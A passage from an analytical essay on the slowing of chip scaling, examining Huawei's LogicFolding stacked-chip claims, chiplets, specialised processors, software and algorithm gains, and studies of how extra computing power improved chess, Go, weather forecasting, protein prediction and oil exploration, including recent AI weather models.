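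Huawei also expects to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Evertiq's *Huawei proposes Tau Scaling Law as successor to Moore's Law* points out that this is an internal estimate. He Tingbo's first paper gives the target as 400 million transistors per square millimetre, by 2031 in one passage and between 2026 and 2035 in another. Huawei calculates density as

2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

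and the same formula gives 386 million for the 1.4-nanometre node on imec's roadmap, so the claimed equivalence is fair. But that node is due in 2028. Going from 238 to 400 million in five years is also only one doubling every 6.7 years, about the same pace as imec's roadmap. If it takes until 2035, the doubling time is 12 years.

### Density, yield and cost

The chip analyst Ian Cutress objects to how Huawei counts transistors. Chip makers normally count them per area of silicon, while Huawei counts them per area of the finished chip. In Zafar's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore’s Law*, Cutress compares a folded chip to a three-bedroom bungalow that gains a second storey with three more bedrooms. The extra storey doubles the number of bedrooms per plot but not per square metre of floor.

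The figure for the flat chip is sound. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres, which gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's formula. Other published figures for this process are as low as 113 million, probably because they average the areas of real circuit blocks. Two full layers would hold about 310 million, but Huawei reports 238 million, so the second layer seems to add only about half as many transistors as the first.

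Per square millimetre of silicon, the folded chip has 119 million transistors, 23% fewer than the flat one. If both wafers cost the same, each transistor costs 30% more, before Huawei pays for the bonding. A cheaper wafer for the lower layer would reduce the increase, but LogicFolding still uses extra silicon to gain speed, and it doesn't deliver the cheaper transistors that Moore's Law predicts.

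Low yield could raise the cost further. A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't pick out the good chips first. If 80% of the chips on each wafer work and the faults are independent, only 64% of the bonded pairs will work. He Tingbo's first paper gives the yield as "~100% with smart redundancy", but that figure appears among the specifications for the vertical connections, so it probably excludes ordinary defects in the wafers. The paper calls the plan economically viable but gives no costs. Cutress adds that bonding takes ten times as much energy per square centimetre as making leading-edge transistors with EUV, and that doing it once in a laboratory is much easier than doing it ten million times in a factory.

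Huawei has since sold the chip, but only in its most expensive phones. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, said that China has very limited advanced manufacturing capacity and that phone chips have to share it with Huawei's AI chips, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. Folding makes this shortage worse because it uses more wafers. The top model costs 2,000 yuan more than its predecessor, but this is weak evidence of what folding costs, because Yu said more expensive memory had added an average of $200, or about 1,340 yuan, to the cost of each phone.

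### Does a folded chip overheat?

When logic is stacked, heat from the lower layer has to pass through other silicon to escape, and both layers share the same footprint. Hutcheson writes in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) that engineers have had the idea of stacking logic for five decades but have made little use of it because of cost and heat. Intel's stacked Lakefield processor ran into both problems and left the market by 2021 after appearing in only two consumer products, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

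In a second paper, He Tingbo replies that critics overestimate the heat because they focus on transistors, while most of a modern chip's energy goes into charging the wires. At the same performance as the flat chip, the AI processor in the Kirin 9050 Pro used 66% less power, the graphics processor 58% less and the fastest general-purpose core 41% less. The AI processor's power density fell by 73%.

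Shorter wires explain only some of these large savings. Huawei lowered the AI processor's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and its clock speed by 63%. Since power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed, these changes alone should have cut power by about 85%. The actual cut of 66% implies that the circuits being switched had about 2.2 times as much capacitance as before. Huawei had replaced one large core and two small ones with four large ones, so it saved power mainly by running more hardware more slowly, as the makers of multicore processors did after 2004. A flat chip with enough extra silicon could save power in much the same way.

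According to the paper, the AI processor's power fell to 34% of its original level and its power per unit area to 27%. These figures imply that its footprint grew by about a quarter, even though it now has two layers, which helps explain why it runs so cool. Folding the signal processor cut its footprint by 40% but its power by only 25%, so its power density rose by 24%. He Tingbo reports that next year's version has a lower power density than the flat original.

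She also acknowledges that the AI, graphics and general-purpose processors all exceed the old chip's power density at full speed. The critics are therefore right that a folded chip gets hotter if designers use all the extra speed. Huawei avoided this by trading much of that extra speed for lower power use.

### What independent tests found

The Chinese review channel Geekerwan tested the chip soon after the first phones went on sale. At the same clock speed, its processor cores used over 30% less power than those of the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to 凤凰网's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). The AI processor reached 67.7 trillion operations a second, close to Huawei's figure of 70 trillion. On the Geekbench 7 speed test, the fastest core scored 1,813, up 14% from 1,596, about the same as the increase in its clock speed. Apple's A19 Pro scored 3,421.

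DonanımHaber's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max'in performansı hayal kırıklığı yarattı* reports much lower scores on the same test, with a single-core average of 1,317. This may be because Geekbench 7 is not yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, which limits the clock speed while the test runs. Either way, the chip is far behind those in the best phones.

Battery life also improved, but less than one might expect from the power figures. The Mate 90 Pro Max lasted 9 hours 56 minutes in Geekerwan's test, 1 hour 42 minutes longer than its predecessor, according to *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026). The gain was 21%, but the battery was 13% larger, so the phone ran only about 6% longer per unit of battery capacity. The screen and radio also use power, and folding the processor doesn't reduce how much they use.

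Geekerwan also had a laboratory cut the chip open. The upper layer holds most of the computing circuits, while the lower one holds mainly cache (fast memory for data in current use) and external connections (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). The lower layer appears to come from an older manufacturing process (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*), although neither Huawei nor its presumed manufacturer, SMIC, has confirmed this. The wires that carry power and signals up through the lower layer take up about 8% of its usable area.

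The chip is less radical than the May paper suggested, because it puts cache below the computing circuits. That is easier to cool than two stacked layers of computing circuits, and AMD has sold processors with stacked cache since 2021. Huawei goes further than AMD by splitting each major block across the two layers and connecting them much more densely. The independent tests confirm that this design saves a useful amount of power without smaller transistors, but they don't show that Huawei can stack three or four layers of computing circuits.

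Smaller transistors would probably have helped more. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, which makes it 5.4 times as efficient. Cutting the power of Huawei's core by 41% would reduce the gap to about 3.2 times. Part of the gap comes from Apple's better core designs. According to All About Industries, Nvidia's Jensen Huang regards LogicFolding as progress for Huawei but not yet a threat to TSMC, and the measurements support this view.

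### Chiplets

Most companies that can buy the best transistors also join several pieces of silicon, but they usually make and test the pieces separately. A chiplet is a small die designed to work with others in the same package. The main advantage is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects land at random and average one per 1,000 square millimetres, a die of 800 square millimetres has a 45% chance of working, and one of 200 square millimetres has an 82% chance. To get 800 working square millimetres, a factory needs about 1,780 square millimetres of silicon if it makes one large die, but about 980 if it makes four small ones and discards the bad ones before joining them.

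Chiplets also let designers use an expensive node only where it helps. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so designers can put large caches on an older, cheaper process. But signals between dies take longer and use more energy than signals within one die.

Stacking the pieces helps with this because it gives data more ways in and out. If connections run only along the edge of a die, doubling its width and length quadruples its computing capacity but only doubles the number of connections. Connections through its surface would also quadruple. He Tingbo uses this argument to predict that AI chips will move from flat packages to stacks, and Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in these chips from about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper, Highlighting LogicFolding Path*.

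The saving from better yield is limited, however. In the example above, even a perfect yield would reduce the silicon needed only from 980 to 800 square millimetres. After that, more computing capacity takes more silicon, as with Nvidia's paired dies.

### Specialised processors

A general-purpose processor uses only a small part of its energy for arithmetic. Horowitz estimated in 2014 that a typical instruction on a 45-nanometre chip used about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 32-bit whole numbers used only 0.1. Fetching the instruction, moving data and controlling the circuits used the rest. A specialised chip can contain thousands of circuits for the same operation and start them all with one instruction.

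Google designed a chip specifically for AI. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes its grid of 65,536 small multipliers, each of which passes its result directly to its neighbour. Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per step, at 700 million steps a second, so the grid performs 92 trillion operations a second. The chip ran Google's AI models about 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chip of the time, although it was made with an older manufacturing process than Intel's.

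Such a gain is hard to repeat. By Horowitz's figures, removing all the overhead of an addition could cut its energy use by a factor of at most about 700, and a real chip would save less because it still has to move its data. Using less precise numbers also saves energy, but a number can't have fewer than one bit. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) compared successive generations of specialised chips and found that once a type of chip had matured, most of its further gains came from better transistors.

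Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, worry about fields that never get specialised chips. For decades, everyone bought roughly the same processors, and the money from each generation paid for the next. A specialised chip was often a bad investment because ordinary processors soon caught up. At their pre-2004 improvement rate of 52% a year, they would catch up with a chip that started ten times as fast in 5.5 years. At the later rate of 22% a year, they would take 11.6 years.

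When general-purpose processors improve more slowly, more large buyers switch to specialised chips. That leaves fewer customers to pay for better general-purpose processors, which then improve more slowly still, and more buyers leave. Thompson and Spanuth expect three kinds of users to fall behind: those whose calculations are too irregular for a specialised chip, those with too small a market, and those who can't coordinate their demand. Designing an advanced chip in 2014 cost an estimated $270 million. At that price, the design alone costs $270 per chip for a company that needs a million chips, and $27,000 per chip for a scientific field that needs ten thousand.

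The argument is convincing about costs but probably too pessimistic about who can share a chip. Nvidia first designed its graphics processors for games, and scientists later adapted their programs to run on them. Fields can also change their methods to suit the available hardware, as weather forecasters have done with AI models. Sales of AI chips also help pay for factories that make other processors, although in 2026 the two kinds of chip are competing for wafers. The users most at risk are those whose problems nobody can turn into large numbers of simple, regular calculations.

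### One program made 60,000 times faster

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, looked for speed gains in software instead. One of their examples was a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers. They first wrote it in the simplest way in the programming language Python, then improved it in six steps on the same 18-core computer.

| Version | Running time | Gain from this step | Total gain |
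| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 25,552 s | | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 s | 10.8 | 11 |
| C | 543 s | 4.4 | 47 |
| C, using all 18 cores | 69.8 s | 7.8 | 366 |
| Work divided into blocks that fit in the cache | 3.80 s | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Compiler told to use vector instructions | 1.10 s | 3.5 | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 s | 2.7 | 62,806 |

The first two steps help because Python works out what each line means every time the line runs, while C translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. The biggest gain comes from dividing the tables into blocks. In the simple version, the processor keeps fetching the same numbers from main memory, but a small block stays in the cache until the processor has finished with it. Vector instructions then apply one operation to several numbers at once.

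The program went from seven hours to less than half a second. That is almost 16 doublings, or about 32 years of Moore's Law. But engineers can remove waste only once, as with the spare space on Moore's early chips. The final version already runs at about 40% of the computer's theoretical maximum, so further rewriting can make it at most 2.5 times faster.

Few real programs have this much waste. Python programmers usually multiply large tables by calling a library that experts have optimised, so they already get most of the gain. In most other software the waste is spread over millions of lines of code, and rewriting it takes a lot of skilled labour. Leiserson and colleagues expect such improvements to be uneven and to give diminishing returns, but many programs have never been optimised in this way.

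### Better algorithms

All seven versions of the program perform the same multiplications and additions, but a better algorithm needs fewer of them. In 1969, Volker Strassen discovered how to multiply two tables, each split into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the method within successively smaller blocks reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 8/7 each time. A table of 4,096 rows can be halved 12 times, so the total reduction is at most (8/7)¹², or about a factor of five, and the extra additions offset some of that.

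Optimisation has gained much more from algorithms. For example, an airline looking for the cheapest crew schedule can describe its costs and rules as equations and inequalities and pass them to a program called a solver. This is linear programming if the quantities can be fractions. If some must be whole numbers, such as the number of pilots on a flight, it is mixed-integer programming, which is much harder.

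*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of the solvers' progress came from computers and how much from algorithms. Old solvers still run on new computers, so researchers can change the computer and the solver separately.

| Type of problem | Gain from machines | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Doubling time of the total |
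| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 20 | 9 | 180 | 2.7 years |
| Mixed-integer | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.0 years |

Solvers for mixed-integer problems kept up with Moore's two-year schedule, and better algorithms contributed more to this than faster machines did. Algorithms alone would have doubled the solvers' speed every 3.5 years.

The gains behind these averages differ hugely between problems. The averages also leave out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish in any reasonable time and the new ones solve in seconds, so they underestimate the progress. A solver for problems that need whole-number answers typically starts by allowing fractions. If the answer includes 2.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most two planes and another with at least three, and it discards any case that can't beat the best schedule found so far. A problem with 100 yes-or-no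 decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and each extra decision doubles that number. If a computer checks the combinations one by one, doubling its speed lets it handle only one more decision in the same time. A better rule for discarding cases can remove most of the combinations at once.

Faster computers also help improve algorithms, because researchers test ideas for solvers by running them on large collections of problems, and faster computers let them test more ideas. Algorithms could therefore improve somewhat more slowly if computing stopped getting cheaper.

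Optimisation may also be an unusually favourable case. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 families of algorithms back to their beginnings. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. For moderately large problems, 30% to 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

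### Which gains can be repeated

Adding layers to a chip shortens its longest wires, but each halving takes four times as many layers. Two layers shorten the wires to 71% of their original length, four to 50%, and sixteen to 25%. A sixteen-layer chip also has sixteen times as much heat to remove as a single layer with the same footprint, unless its circuits run more slowly. Huawei's planned clock speeds reflect this, rising from 3.1 gigahertz in 2026 to 4 gigahertz in 2029, or about 9% a year. Intel demonstrated 4 gigahertz in 2002, though in a chip that could use far more power than a phone's.

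Specialised chips and rewritten programs can give a field a very large gain in performance, but usually only once. A tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings, so a field that makes this gain when transistors stop shrinking can keep doubling performance every two years for another six or seven years. Many fields still have such gains available, which is a good reason to expect the effects of slower chip scaling to arrive late and at different times in different fields.

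Only algorithms have a long record of repeated gains that need neither smaller transistors nor more silicon. They have also improved quickly in AI training. But nobody can plan when the next discovery will come, and some algorithms are already close to the minimum number of steps. For example, any algorithm that adds two tables of numbers has to read every entry.

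## Weather forecasts, chess, Go, protein structures and oil wells

The more a field has gained from improving chips, the more it loses when they improve more slowly. In his study of Swedish firms, Thompson could measure these gains only through sales. In 2022 Thompson and colleagues measured them more directly in five fields by comparing the computing power of successive systems with how well those systems performed. Nobody has produced more direct evidence of how much computing power has improved performance, though the results probably overstate its contribution.

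### What a tenfold increase buys

For each field, the researchers collected figures on computing power and performance and fitted the line

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The logarithm rises by one when computing power rises tenfold, so b is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing | Observations | Variation explained |
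| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | average error | 0.33 °F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structures | match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | share that succeed | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Elo ratings predict results between players. Someone rated 242 points above an opponent should win about 80% of the points in a long match. Doubling computing power gives 0.3 times the gain the table shows for a tenfold increase, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. This works out to 73 Elo points in chess, or a tenth of a degree in a weather forecast.

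The central finding is that an exponential increase in computing power produces only a linear improvement. If ten times the computing adds 242 Elo points, a hundred times adds 484 and a thousand times adds 726. Chess shows why this might happen. A chess program looks ahead through moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player has 10 possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead means judging a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computing, so if each one adds about the same amount to playing strength, the rating grows with the logarithm of computing power.

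The straight line can't continue forever in most of these fields, because forecast error can't fall below zero and no more than 100% of wells can succeed. The data fit another formula about equally well, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent between 0.02 and 0.11. The practical difference is small, because even with this formula, an exponent of 0.05 means that doubling performance takes about a million (2²⁰) times the computing power.

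Thompson and colleagues infer that progress in many fields will slow when computing stops getting cheaper. Suppose a forecasting centre spends $10 million on computers, and each improvement in its forecasts needs ten times the computing power of the last. If the price of computing halves every two years, the centre can wait 6.6 years and buy the power for its next improvement for the same $10 million. If the price stays the same, that improvement costs $100 million and the one after it costs $1 billion.

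Falling prices account for only part of the growth in computing power. In all five fields, spending on computing also rose by orders of magnitude over long periods. In chess, spending peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and has fallen since. In an interview with MIT News, Thompson accepted that other kinds of innovation, such as specialised chips, can make up for some of the loss, but argued that in many applications the gains from Moore's Law were too large to replace.

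### How much of the credit belongs to computers?

Computing power "explains" between 49 and 94% of the improvement in these fields, according to the paper. This sounds like the share of progress that would have disappeared without better computers, but it is a narrower statistic:

share explained = 1 − (variance around the fitted line / variance around the average)

It measures how closely the points follow the line. A high value doesn't show that one thing caused the other, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will fit a line well.

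This is a serious problem for the weather result. The computing power of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US weather service, grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in its logarithm. The year, or anything else that grew steadily over the period, would therefore predict forecast errors almost as well as computing power does. Several other things did grow steadily. *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) lists new types of observations and better descriptions of physical processes among the main sources of progress, along with finer resolution.

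One standard way to reduce the problem is to compare changes instead of levels and check whether performance improved more when computing power rose more. The paper does this in an appendix.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing, using levels | Using changes | Variation in changes explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 242 points | 93 points | 3% |
| Go | 246 points | 209 points | 24% |
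| Three-day forecasts | 0.33 °F | 0.21 °F | 37% |
| Five-day forecasts | 0.33 °F | 0.10 °F | 8% |
| Protein structures | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 95% |
| BP's wells | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points | 18% |

More computing is still associated with better performance in every field, but most of the effects shrink. The chess result is only weakly significant, and it uses 82 observations, compared with 31 in the main result, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. For forecasts of four to seven days, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Thompson and colleagues reply that this test is too strict, because programmers need time to make use of a new machine and the test counts only immediate gains. That objection is fair, so the true effect is probably between the two columns.

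Thompson and colleagues' main answer is that engineers have already tested for cause and effect by experiment. For example, a weather service can let a forecast that has to be ready in one hour run for two as a trial. If the longer run is more accurate, the service has a reason to buy a computer that can do the same work in one hour. The researchers add that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers without evidence that the machines helped.

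Trials like this show that extra computing helps even when the program stays the same, but the systems in the paper's data also had improving programs. The paper counts new algorithms that make use of extra computing as part of computing's contribution. Thompson told MIT News that users have to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more power, and that much of the ingenuity in these fields goes into this redesign.

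#### Proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In a regular contest called CASP, research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the contest and found only five systems with enough information to work out their computing power, so one or two systems can determine the whole fitted line. Two of the five were versions of AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and the figure for the first AlphaFold is a rough estimate based on a similar program.

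The paper therefore includes a second test, using data from Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein structures on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. Its researchers ran the same program with different amounts of computing. For the hardest proteins, the regression shows that ten times the computing raised the score by only 0.3 points out of 100, and for easier ones by 0.6 to 0.8. (The paper's text gives the gains as 3 to 8%, about ten times too high for these results.)

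The main estimate of 6.7 points also comes from the hardest type of problem, and it is more than twenty times the gain that Rosetta's program got from extra computing alone. Most of AlphaFold's advantage must have come from a method that could use the computing well. The Rosetta test also shows that the share of variation explained is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Computing power explains 77 to 97% of the variation there because the researchers changed nothing else.

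#### Oil wells

To find oil, companies send sound waves into the ground, record the echoes and calculate which rock layers would produce them. In the 1970s computers could do this only in two-dimensional slices, but by 1982 they could do it in three dimensions. The paper cites success rates of about 70% for wells drilled with three-dimensional surveys and 30 to 35% for wells drilled without them. A much better method became practical once computers were powerful enough, as the tractability claim predicts.

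The figure of 43 percentage points is much less reliable. The researchers wanted to study four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100% from year to year, so they used only BP. Finding oil also gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so they had to estimate how fast BP's success rate would have fallen without better computers, which they put at 14 percentage points a year.

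Between 1999 and 2020 BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, or by 5.3 tenfold steps. At 43 percentage points per step, this growth should have added 228 points to the success rate, while increasing difficulty should have removed 294. Neither number makes much sense for a rate that has to stay between 0 and 100%. Because BP's computing power grew at an almost steady rate, the regression can't separate its effect well from that of increasing difficulty, and an error in one estimate changes the other.

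#### Chess and Go

The chess result has better support. When planning the machine, Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed, close to the paper's 242.

But better algorithms can do as much as faster hardware. Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors to examine 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Hippke, which suggests that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor of 1994. The regression attributes 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, but that figure includes much of the contribution of algorithms, which improved during the same decades.

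In Go, computing power explains only half of the variation in how well programs play. The computing power they used doubled about every year from 1990, but they improved suddenly with a new algorithm in 2006. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, plays out many possible continuations of a game, partly at random, and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, using roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. AlphaGo needed both the computing power and the new methods, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

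### Forecasting with equations

It is easy to see how more computing improves a weather forecast. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It then uses the equations of physics to calculate these values a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

Smaller boxes can represent mountains, coastlines and storms more accurately. But halving the length, width and height of each box produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many boxes. The time steps usually have to be shorter too, because air would otherwise cross too much of a box in one step, and this can double the amount of computation again. Forecasters often keep the number of vertical layers the same and halve only the horizontal spacing and the time step, which takes eight times as much computation.

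Halving the width of the boxes takes eight times as much computing, which is three doublings, so at Moore's pace a forecasting centre could do it every six years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leader in global forecasting, went from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. The width halved about four and a half times, or once every eight years or so, and by the eightfold rule this took almost 13,000 times as much computing.

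Centres also run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. Such a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how likely different outcomes are, but it can easily multiply the computing power needed by 50 to 100. Many forecasters would like to shrink the boxes to 1 kilometre and add more layers and variables. This would take about 2,000 times the computing power, or 11 doublings, which is 22 years on Moore's schedule.

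NOAA's computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, doubling about every 18 months, faster than the number of transistors per chip. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 °F. Roughly halving the error took about 100 million times more computing power, along with better observations and programs.

Thompson told MIT News that forecasts improve noticeably when NOAA installs a bigger computer. The comparison of changes supports this for three-day forecasts but provides little evidence for longer ones.

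### The two-week limit

More computing can't extend daily forecasts indefinitely, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the time of year. In the 1960s the MIT mathematician Edward Lorenz argued that this error growth limits even a nearly perfect model.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*. They ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model ten times from each of six dates, simulating 20 days per run, and varied the starting conditions by about the uncertainty in real measurements. When they repeated the runs with differences one tenth as large, useful forecasts extended by up to five days, from about 10 days to 15. In one example, the model's main forecast for 15 days ahead missed a cold spell in northern Europe. A second forecast, made after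 a tiny change to the starting conditions, differed from the first about as much as the first differed from the real weather.

If errors doubled at a constant rate, a gain of five days from a tenfold improvement would mean they doubled every day and a half, and each further tenfold improvement would add another five days. Forecasts could then reach any distance into the future, but the errors at the start would have to shrink exponentially. But Lorenz argued that small errors grow faster than large ones. A mistake about one thundercloud spreads to its surroundings within hours, while a mistake about a large storm system takes days to spread across a continent.

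A rough calculation shows why this creates a limit. In a common model of turbulence, an error at half the size takes 63% as long to double in width. If the last doubling, up to the scale of whole weather systems, takes five days, the one before takes 3.15 days, the one before that 2 days, and so on. The total for infinitely many stages is

5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

Even an infinitely small error ruins the forecast after about two weeks. Measuring the wind around every tree would extend the forecast only slightly, because errors at that scale grow almost immediately.

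Useful forecasts reached about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and 10 days by the late 2010s, and a few more days of improvement may be possible. But if Lorenz was right, no number of doublings will make it possible to forecast the weather on a particular day two months from now, which is a clear counterexample to the tractability claim. Averages over longer periods, such as whether a season will be warmer than usual, do not have the same limit.

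*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the main recent challenge to the limit. The researchers used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 to fit the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and a smaller set tuned over 32 days kept some skill for more than 30 days. Starting conditions that allow such long forecasts therefore exist, at least for this model, but the researchers could find them only because they already knew what weather had followed.

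The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast more than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. In November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) found that changing GraphCast improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting conditions did. When the researchers kept only the changes to the starting conditions that helped both models, the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%.

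GraphCast's grid boxes in these experiments were also about 110 kilometres wide, too large to capture the small storms in which errors grow fastest. The two-week limit may be somewhat too short, but these results are not strong evidence against it.

### AI weather models

An AI weather model uses a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, instead of solving the equations of physics. Developers train the network on decades of past weather until it can predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point extends the forecast to two weeks.

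ECMWF began using an AI model for its regular forecasts on 25 February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI model's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables. Its rain forecasts are as good as those the physics model made up to a day later. The AI model achieves this with grid boxes 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model. It tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, but ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that a second AI system can largely correct this. The physics model also improved, and ECMWF's forecasts gained more skill in 2025 than in any other year for over a decade.

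In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* that predicts a hurricane's path, its strength and the extent of its winds. Forecasters used to need two kinds of model for this, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). A coarse global model predicts a storm's path best, because winds across a whole ocean steer it, but the storm's strength depends on small-scale processes near its centre, which seemed to require a model with very small boxes. DeepMind instead trained one model on both global weather and records of almost 5,000 storms.

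In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind says such a gain normally takes a decade. That seems about right, since Zhang and colleagues report that storm-track forecasts had been gaining almost a day of lead time per decade.

Forecasts made in real time support these tests. For the first 13 named Atlantic storms of 2025, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts had an average error of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for NOAA's main physics model, the Global Forecast System (GFS). Jacobs (2025) reports these preliminary figures, from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*. The comparison leaves out ECMWF's physics model, which is usually more accurate than the GFS. Lowry (2026) writes in *The AI Model that Continues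 to Blow Away the Competition* that by September 2026, DeepMind's model was again predicting storm tracks more accurately than all other public models and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

The center's forecasters still make the final decision. Dan Brown, who runs its operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

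#### The cost of running and training them

NOAA introduced its own AI model in December 2025. The model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs, and is more accurate for many large-scale features, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). This reduction of about 330-fold equals 8.4 doublings, or 17 years of Moore's Law. NOAA's AI ensemble matches the physics ensemble with 9% of the computing, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. ECMWF reports that its own AI forecasts cut energy use about 1,000-fold.

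These results test the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted. By that line, cutting computing power 330-fold, or about two and a half tenfold steps, should make a three-day forecast about 0.8 °F worse. Instead, NOAA got forecasts of similar or better quality. The line describes how forecasters used computers up to 2017, and it need not hold for new methods.

But the computing needed to run a model doesn't include what was needed to train it, as a NOAA scientist pointed out to TechSpot. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the type of model that DeepMind now uses for hurricanes. It consists of four neural networks, each of which took the equivalent of 490 days to train on a single Google AI chip. Once trained, the model produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one chip.

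Training therefore used as much chip time as 2.8 million forecasts. DeepMind now generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm. At four runs a day, these forecasts would take almost two years to use as much computing as training did. A weather service can also avoid most of the computing needed for training by adapting an existing model, as NOAA did with one of DeepMind's, according to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*.

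#### What they still need from physics

The AI models have not replaced the supercomputers, because they depend on physics models. They are trained mainly on ERA5, an archive of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining old observations with a physics model from 2016, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. AI developers thus benefit from decades of work on physics models and from a great deal of computing that isn't counted in their own training costs. The AI models may also copy some of the physics model's mistakes, since Vonich and Hakim cite evidence that these get into the data wherever observations are sparse.

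A forecast also has to start from an estimate of the current weather. The latest measurements from weather stations, satellites and aircraft leave gaps, so forecasting centres combine them with a short forecast from a physics model. After its upgrade in May 2026, ECMWF's AI ensemble still used starting conditions from the physics model, and ECMWF continues to run both systems. NOAA also found that an ensemble combining AI and physics forecasts was consistently more accurate than an ensemble of either kind alone.

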